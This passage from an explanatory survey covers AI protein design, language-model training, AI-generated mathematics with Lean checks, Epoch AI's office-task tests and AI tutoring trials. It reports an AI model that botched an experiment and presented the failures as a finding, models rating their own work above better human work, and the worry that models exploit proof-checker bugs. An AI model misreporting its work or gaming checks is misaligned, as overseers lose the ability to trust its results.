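The experiment also tested the computer filter. Within a target, the scores were useful. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same rankings. But the scores were a poor guide to whether a whole target would fail. None of the 90 designs for the bacterial protein MBP bound, and only three of 90 did for BBF-14, a computer-designed protein. The median scores for these two targets were about 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of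 90 designs bound. Tools trained on natural proteins might have done badly with BBF-14 because it has no evolutionary history, but that would not explain the worse result for MBP, which is natural.

Adaptyv had already run open competitions on six of the targets, using the same laboratory and type of test. The table counts only comparable small binders designed from scratch.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
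|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv, which sells such tests, wrote that Claude surpassed the hit rates of all Adaptyv's competitions, and that its rate for 15-PGDH was more than three times higher. Each side had one hit for 15-PGDH. The differences for EGFR and 15-PGDH are small enough to be due to chance, while the other four are statistically clear.

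Even those four do not prove that Claude designs better than experts. The competitions were open to experts and non-experts alike, and Claude's reading list included published results from four of the competitions, among them TREM2, RBX1 and Nipah. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matched campaign with human experts and does not claim to have beaten them. The fairest comparison is for RBX1, where the laboratory remade the competition's winning design and tested it alongside Claude's. Claude's best design had a K_D of 3.9 nM and the winning design had a K_D of 45 nM. The winning design's K_D was 26 nM when it was tested in the competition, so tests of the same protein on different days can differ by nearly a factor of two.

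Larger competitions may make methods easier to compare. Proteinbase's *Anthropic × Adaptyv Protein Design Competition*, which ran from late September to the end of October 2026, promised to test more than 5,000 designs in one laboratory and publish every result.

### What binding leaves untested

A binding test does not show that a design has the intended shape. Watson and colleagues solved the structure of one RFdiffusion binder attached to an influenza protein, and it matched the design to within 0.63 Å. Shanehsazzadeh's team solved no structures, so there are only predictions of how Claude's designs attach.

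Showing that a protein binds its target does not establish that the binding has any useful effect. Adaptyv lists the later stages on the way to a medicine: the protein must be stable and possible to manufacture, work in living cells, work in more realistic models of human tissue, and finally be safe and effective in patients. Some teams have tested their designs in cells. Biohub's binders for PD-L1, a protein that cancer cells use to avoid immune attack, restored signalling in immune cells in laboratory tests. A competition called Bits to Binders tested 11,984 designs by checking whether immune cells that carried them multiplied and functioned. Bozkurt's *Beyond Structure and Affinity* reanalyses the competition's data together with data from the EGFR competition and concludes that current evaluation, which centres on structure and binding strength, does not reliably predict which designs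 will succeed.

For animal studies, a binder must also attach to the animal's version of the protein, and one designed for the human version may not. Twist tested 233 of Claude's binders on the matching mouse proteins, and 130 bound. The share ranged from 68 of 69 for TREM2 to 2 of 36 for PD-L1. The number of differences between the human and mouse proteins at the predicted attachment site did not predict which binders would work.

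AlphaFold 2 has been available long enough for researchers to look for effects on medicine. According to Kellogg Insight, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that biologists now study many more proteins whose structures were previously unknown. The economists found no significant effect on drug development so far, which Hill attributes to the many other bottlenecks between knowing a protein's structure and developing a drug.

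## Language models and mathematics: from imitating text to checkable answers

A laboratory needs days or weeks to find out whether a designed protein binds its target, but a computer can compare a model's numerical answer with the correct one almost instantly. Engineers can therefore score a language model on millions of answers while they train it. Developers first trained language models to predict text that people had written, then to copy demonstrations, then to produce answers that human raters approved of. Training on answers that a program can check became a major stage only around 2024.

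### Text, demonstrations and ratings

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers adjust the model to make the probability p of the token that actually came next as high as possible. The penalty is −ln p, as in behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the writer's action. If 70% of writers complete a sentence correctly and 30% repeat a common error, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the error a probability of 0.3.

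A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of answering it. In the second stage, engineers therefore use the same formula to train it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses that people wrote.

For the third stage, raters compare several responses to the same request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r that predicts the raters' choices:

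probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with responses in place of players. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations. The Diplomacy programs had a similar penalty for departing from human play. Raters preferred the responses of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

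At this stage, human approval replaced resemblance to a human response as the measure of success. Approval is still limited by what raters can recognise, and few people can tell from a single reading whether a long proof is correct.

### How far copying alone can go

Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied, and a language model can also outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the written moves of chess games between players below a certain rating. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

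The improvement comes from how the model picks its moves. Engineers can change a setting called the temperature, τ, which turns each probability p into

new probability = p^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all moves)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already the most probable move. Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in some position. The effect depends on whether the other 60% make three different mistakes equally often or all make the same one:

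| Temperature | Chance of the right move, three different mistakes | Chance of the right move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players in the data. It removes the mistakes on which they differ, but when most of them make the same mistake, the model almost certainly makes it too.

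Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of gain skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, experts are good at different things and the model follows the right one for each question. In skill generalisation, the model combines what several experts know to answer a question none of them could answer alone. The researchers studied all three with simulated experts, each of whom knew part of a network of facts, and found that a model's ability to surpass its sources depended on how diverse the data were.

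Copying can therefore produce a model better than any single person it learned from. But the training formula does not measure whether an answer is right, so the model cannot learn from its own successes and failures.

### One update with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers provides that measure. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the answers with each other.

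Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model writes out four solutions, which end in 5050, 5000, 5100 and 5050. A program compares each with the stored answer, 5050, and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. Each solution then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

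For the correct solutions this is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and for the wrong ones (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Leaving aside a limit on how far one update can go, training then changes the model to increase

Σ advantage × ln p(solution)

When a solution's advantage is +1, this is the behavioural cloning formula. The model learns to imitate its own correct solutions and avoid its own wrong ones, and the calculation uses no human solutions.

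The same advantage applies to every token of a solution. Training therefore makes a faulty step more likely if the solution still reaches the correct answer, and gives no credit for good steps if only the last line is wrong. These errors partly average out over many problems, because sound steps lead to correct answers more often than faulty ones do.

If only one of the four solutions had been correct, it would have had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing, so engineers need problems that the model already solves some of the time.

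### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained this way. It started from DeepSeek's pretrained model and skipped the stage of copying demonstrations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the model's rewards as simple rules. One rule checked the result, either by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the program the model had written. Another checked that the model set out its reasoning in the required format.

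At the start of this training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt, and by the end more than 70%. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and the model began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although it had been given no examples of this to copy.

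DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a model that had learned from an enormous amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, began with random moves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed this start because a model that wrote random tokens would practically never reach a correct answer, so all its rewards would be zero and the update formula would never improve it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first model reasoned well, but its solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. Its rewards did not depend on readability. To make the solutions easier to read, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, and brought back some human-style training. The company first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting slightly lower performance in return for reasoning that people could follow.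 Later stages used about 800,000 selected examples, covering writing as well as reasoning, and a reward based on human preferences.

### The bitter lesson and the era of experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued in 2019 that AI research keeps moving in this direction. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding into programs, which satisfied them and helped at first. Progress then slowed, and search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook the handmade ones. Sutton concluded that researchers should build programs that can make discoveries, rather than programs that contain what people have already discovered.

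The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still contributing, but in different ways. The image-recognition networks of the time worked because their designers had built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture. People had also chosen and labelled the training images, and they designed new networks for new problems. Brooks added that computing power costs money and uses energy, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as before.

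Sutton has the stronger argument about vision, since later networks without that built-in assumption did just as well when they had enough data. But Brooks is right that people still decide a great deal. DeepSeek's engineers chose the problems, wrote the reward rules and started from human text. Sutton's lesson also concerns fields where more computing power brings a program closer to an agreed goal. In the cooperative games, more self-play only made a program stick more firmly to conventions that human partners did not share.

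Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton extended the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect useful human data to run out, and point out that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

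Silver and Sutton also object to using human ratings as rewards. A rater usually judges a plan before anyone carries it out, so a model trained on ratings cannot learn a strategy that raters underrate. They would instead take rewards from results in the world, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness assistant or exam results for a tutor, and use the user's feedback to decide how to combine them. This resembles the move from expert approval to outcome measures and has the same weakness, which is that a real outcome can be a poor measure of what matters. The American health programme learned from actual spending and still underestimated the needs of Black patients.

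### New abilities or better use of old ones

Silver and Sutton's hopes depend on whether training on rewards can take a model beyond what it picked up from human text. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, doubted that the methods of the time did so. They compared trained models with the pretrained models they started from, and gave both many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

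pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the pretrained model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Pretrained model, average of the two problems | Trained model, average of the two problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had enough attempts. The pretrained models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all. Six popular versions of the method gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's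 solutions added new patterns of reasoning.

A model can get the right answer on this test by luck. The answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning on the hardest problems and found sound solutions for most of them. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to reject correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

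Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks. The model learned to solve some tasks that the pretrained model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the pretrained model, if engineers arrange the problems in a suitable order. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the two sides. It used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were hard for the model but not out of reach, as the update formula would suggest.

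The distinction also matters less in practice than it seems. The network trained on human games already gave AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol a probability of 1 in 10,000, so by this standard the move was not a new ability either. A model of little use can change a field if its chance of finding a proof rises from one in a million attempts to one in ten.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is a good test of how far this kind of training can go, because it has both famous unsolved problems and proof checkers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of these problems fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as an ordinary ChatGPT Pro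 subscriber uses in three hours, which the paper values very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced something to publish on 9% of them and a full solution to about 6%. The figures are a poor guide to how it would do on a particular problem that a mathematician cared about, but solving 6% is remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve.

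The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part ½. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing part of it. The proof implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, that limit is about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would lower it to about 10⁴⁰.

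A proof of the full hypothesis followed within weeks. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) dates the proof to 20 November and credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with the company's internal Claude models.

djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. The list includes solutions by AI and by people with heavy help from AI. Critics had suggested that AI mostly finds counterexamples, where a program can simply try many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's own release was similar, with 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems.

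Counting the famous problems AI has solved compares it with earlier generations of mathematicians, much as a contest would. The count is hard to dispute, but how often a problem is mentioned measures how much it interests mathematicians, and AI companies had good reason to target famous problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for new mathematics. Other results in the release also depend on each other. Hilbert's tenth problem is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians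 have known since 1970 that none can. A 62-page paper in the release deals with the version for fractions, which had remained open. It relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it too.

### What a Lean check establishes

Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. New proofs can build on Mathlib, Lean's large library of verified mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks Lean proofs.

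According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, about 45% of OpenAI's papers had some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals stem from one error, and an error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of falling in a paper without code. The better reason to trust the code is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in it.

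The kernel cannot tell whether the statement it has checked is the one in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any n of 3 or more. A careless author might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is then false, since a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement anyway, because it checks only that the code makes sense. It would refuse any proof.

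A false statement is therefore a fairly safe mistake, but a true statement that is weaker than the author intended is dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

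The work needed to compare the two statements varies enormously. For the result on the zeta function, Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement has nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake. The company Axiom had its AI prove a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly in a library that AI wrote. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

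Someone also has to run the check, which can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of computer memory trying to check it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs. This raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen a model do so unless someone asked it to, but still thought the checkers needed to be verified. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind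 the proof is consistent. People used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so anyone can check a proof with several programs written by different people, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. This leaves very little doubt that a checked proof is valid. For results like the classification of finite simple groups, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the theorem is stated correctly, which only people who understand the mathematics can check.

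### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration opposing how AI companies were using famous problems. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

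The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that understanding had grown, because the solution almost always required a new idea. Other mathematicians then studied the idea, simplified it and connected it with what they already knew, until it could appear in a textbook. A company that solves problems as a benchmark can produce a solution without any of this. The medallists warn that a stream of true-or-false verdicts could even do damage, for example because companies announce results too quickly to explain the methods properly or credit earlier work. They also point out that supervisors give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

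This is Goodhart's law again, though it doesn't require anyone to cheat. A Lean-checked proof really is a proof, but the medallists would still say that it may miss the point. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston to the same effect: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, with symbolic algebra and with computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though no single person can fully absorb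 it. Groups of mathematicians could interpret an AI's proofs in the same way.

Nguyen's reply shows that understanding can come after a proof, but not that it will. The classification took decades, during which many people learned the subject by working on it, whereas OpenAI published 722 papers in a day. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They support putting all of mathematics into Lean, but expect that doing it as fast as possible, as some propose, would cause lasting damage.

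Early reactions to the October release suggest that the proofs contain ideas worth learning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The paper on the zeta function also contains an idea that can be described. By its own account, it makes two existing methods of comparison compatible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers could do many new things with them, and he argues that this is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. Even OpenAI's mathematical advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

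Both sides want people to understand the results. Proof checkers and counts of solved problems don't measure understanding, but an outcome measure could. Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters on new puzzles before and after the players studied AlphaZero's ideas. Mathematicians could similarly test whether reading an AI's proof helps people solve related problems that they could not solve before. Such a study would be slow, but it would be more informative about the medallists' concern than another hundred solutions.

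djbinder compares the shock to what Go professionals went through after AlphaGo, but notes an important difference. Go players can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become. A theorem needs proving only once, so a mathematician who loses the race to prove it cannot have the same contest again.

### Office work that Epoch AI graded by hand

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The grading was a form of expert approval, because staff checked each result by hand against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

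In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so a score of 65% does not mean they are two thirds of the way to doing the job.

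GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding. An automatic test might well have passed the work because the program ran and produced numbers, but a researcher grading it could see that the finding came from an error in the set-up. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart too crowded to read.

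The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. This fits the way developers train them, because a program can check code far more easily than a research plan, but clearly defined tasks may simply be easier. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

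A second round followed in November, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The tasks come from one small organisation with its own tastes, and a list of requirements for employees gives no extra credit for work that is better than an employee's. Grading by hand also takes far more effort than running an ordinary benchmark. Epoch could not have avoided that effort by having the models do the grading, because the models rated their own output above better work by people.

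## Tutoring by language models: judged by teachers or by what students learn

Conversation was the hardest part of a human tutor to copy, and by 1995 Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon had given up trying. Language models made conversation easy, and researchers returned to the aim of imitating human tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that AutoTutor's designers had to write every teaching rule by hand, whereas a single prompt is now enough to build a fluent tutor. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, by physicists at Harvard, asked whether an AI tutor could mimic the experience of learning from an expert human tutor. The economist Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that AI tutors might get better the more they mirror human tutors. Daniel Gillick, who co-wrote an earlier paper on Google's tutoring model LearnLM, disagreed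 with this aim in a 2025 essay, *AI tutors should not approximate human tutors*.

### What evaluators measure

Evaluators mostly score language-model tutors on how well they appear to teach. Scoring them on correctness would reward the wrong behaviour, because a model trained to be correct will usually just give the student the answer. Good tutors often hold the answer back and ask a question or point to a mistake. Evaluators therefore have teachers, or a language model standing in for them, rate whether a reply finds the student's mistake and offers useful guidance. When teachers do the rating, this is expert approval, which has its usual limit that a message can look like good teaching to a teacher and still teach the student nothing.

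Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutors, of which 77 (87.5%) evaluated the quality of the teaching and 34 (38.6%) measured any later result for the learner or the task. There was especially little evidence on whether students could apply what they had learned to new material or remember it later. In one of the studies, students found a conversational program more engaging than reading but did not learn significantly more in the short term.

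Only 20 of the 88 studies had a tutor that explicitly estimated what the student knew, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the tutor did next. The LISP tutor did both decades earlier.

Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026) counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, where the March review had found none. The reviewers still warn against applying the findings broadly to American schools. The review covers research published up to June 2026, so it omits several of the largest trials, which came out later.

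### LearnLM and its human supervisors

One trial reported both teachers' approval and students' results. The LearnLM Team (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested Google's model on Eedi, an online mathematics platform that many British schools use. The trial lasted seven weeks and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. It compared three kinds of help, which students received after getting the first question of a unit wrong:

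- 91 students always received a prewritten hint about their mistake.
- The other 74 had a typed chat. In some sessions, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages.
- In the rest of the chat sessions, LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it.

Each wrong answer to an Eedi question is designed to indicate a particular misconception, and the platform supplied that misconception to LearnLM. The model therefore did not have to diagnose the student's mistake, a task human tutors seldom do well.

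The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. They later found five factual errors, but they looked only at the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor missed and approved.

| Share of students who answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM, supervised |
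|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students faced a new problem on a new topic without help. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The team puts the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. Supervised LearnLM was therefore probably not much worse than human tutors, but the evidence that it was better is only moderate. Students switched between the two kinds of chat, so the trial could not measure the effect of having one kind for months.

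A human checked every message from LearnLM before a student received it. The trial therefore compared tutors who had LearnLM's help with tutors who did not, and had no group in which LearnLM tutored alone. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* nevertheless describes the results as suggesting that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

The supervising tutors' edits suggest what might have gone wrong without them. Most concerned pace or tone rather than mathematics. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to move on while the model tried to explore the problem further. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone.

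Another trial used AI to support human tutors in an online mathematics programme for 1,013 students at nine schools (J-PAL, *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*). Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutors received suggestions from a language model, and that the least experienced tutors gained the most.

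### Solving problems with help and without it

Students can solve more problems with an AI tutor without learning more, so practice results alone can make a tutor look more effective than it is. Oreopoulos and Low summarise an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which some high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4. These students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams, which they took without it. Another group used a version restricted to tutor-like guidance, which avoided this harm.

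*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the experiment, 334 university students prepared for an exam using a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor, or a textbook with an AI tutor that became available only after they had read on their own. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access worked better than restricted access. But Bastani and colleagues limited what the tutor would reveal, while Fischer and colleagues limited when students could use it. Students reading a textbook also have fewer answers to copy than students working through practice problems.

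Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge compared an AI tutor with human ones in an experiment with students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. Downes (2026) comments on the experiment in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, and 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, gives the results. The researchers randomly assigned students to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students then worked on hard mathematics problems for two rounds of 20 minutes. Both kinds of tutor gave hints and withheld answers.

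In an analysis of 149 students' answers, students with a human tutor solved the most problems. Afterwards, 5.8% of them said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of students with the AI tutor and 32% of those with the search engine. In the second round, students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort than those with a human tutor. Ennion thinks the AI tutor helped students keep going, while human tutors were better at noticing confusion and frustration. That fits the edits in the LearnLM trial. More effort could also mean that the AI's help was less useful. The students had help available while solving these problems, so the number they solved doesn't measure what they could have done alone.

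Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) similarly describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* adds that the British government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged students, although researchers warn that evidence for them is lacking.

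Even when help improves a student's next answer, the benefit may not last. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get the next attempt right, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. Explanations in the LISP tutor had followed the same pattern.

### What the other students were doing

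In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Harvard physicists Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor with 194 students in an introductory physics course. Each student learned one topic in class and another from the tutor, in random order. On a test given straight afterwards, students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class. KQED reports that the AI lesson also took less time.

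The researchers compared the program with a well-designed class in which students actively worked on the material, and no student had a human tutor. Students in a class share the teacher's attention and have to keep roughly the same pace, so a program can do better than a class without teaching as well as a good human tutor. The experiment covered only two lessons, and the researchers had built the program specially for that course. No group used a program designed differently, so the experiment cannot show whether resemblance to an expert tutor caused the gain.

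It is harder for an AI tutor to improve on the comparison group's results if that group already uses good software. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a conversational AI.

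Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year on the district's regular mathematics test, and 0.08 in the second year. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14, which is the estimate for a student who took part for the whole second year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, so those in the chosen grades spent only about 61% of their terms in them:

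0.084 / 0.61 = 0.14

This is a fair estimate for the whole programme, though it assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left. It says nothing about how much of the gain came from Khanmigo. Students in the chosen grades practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found gains of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used practice most efficiently. At those rates, practice alone would give:

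10.8 × 0.0047 = 0.05

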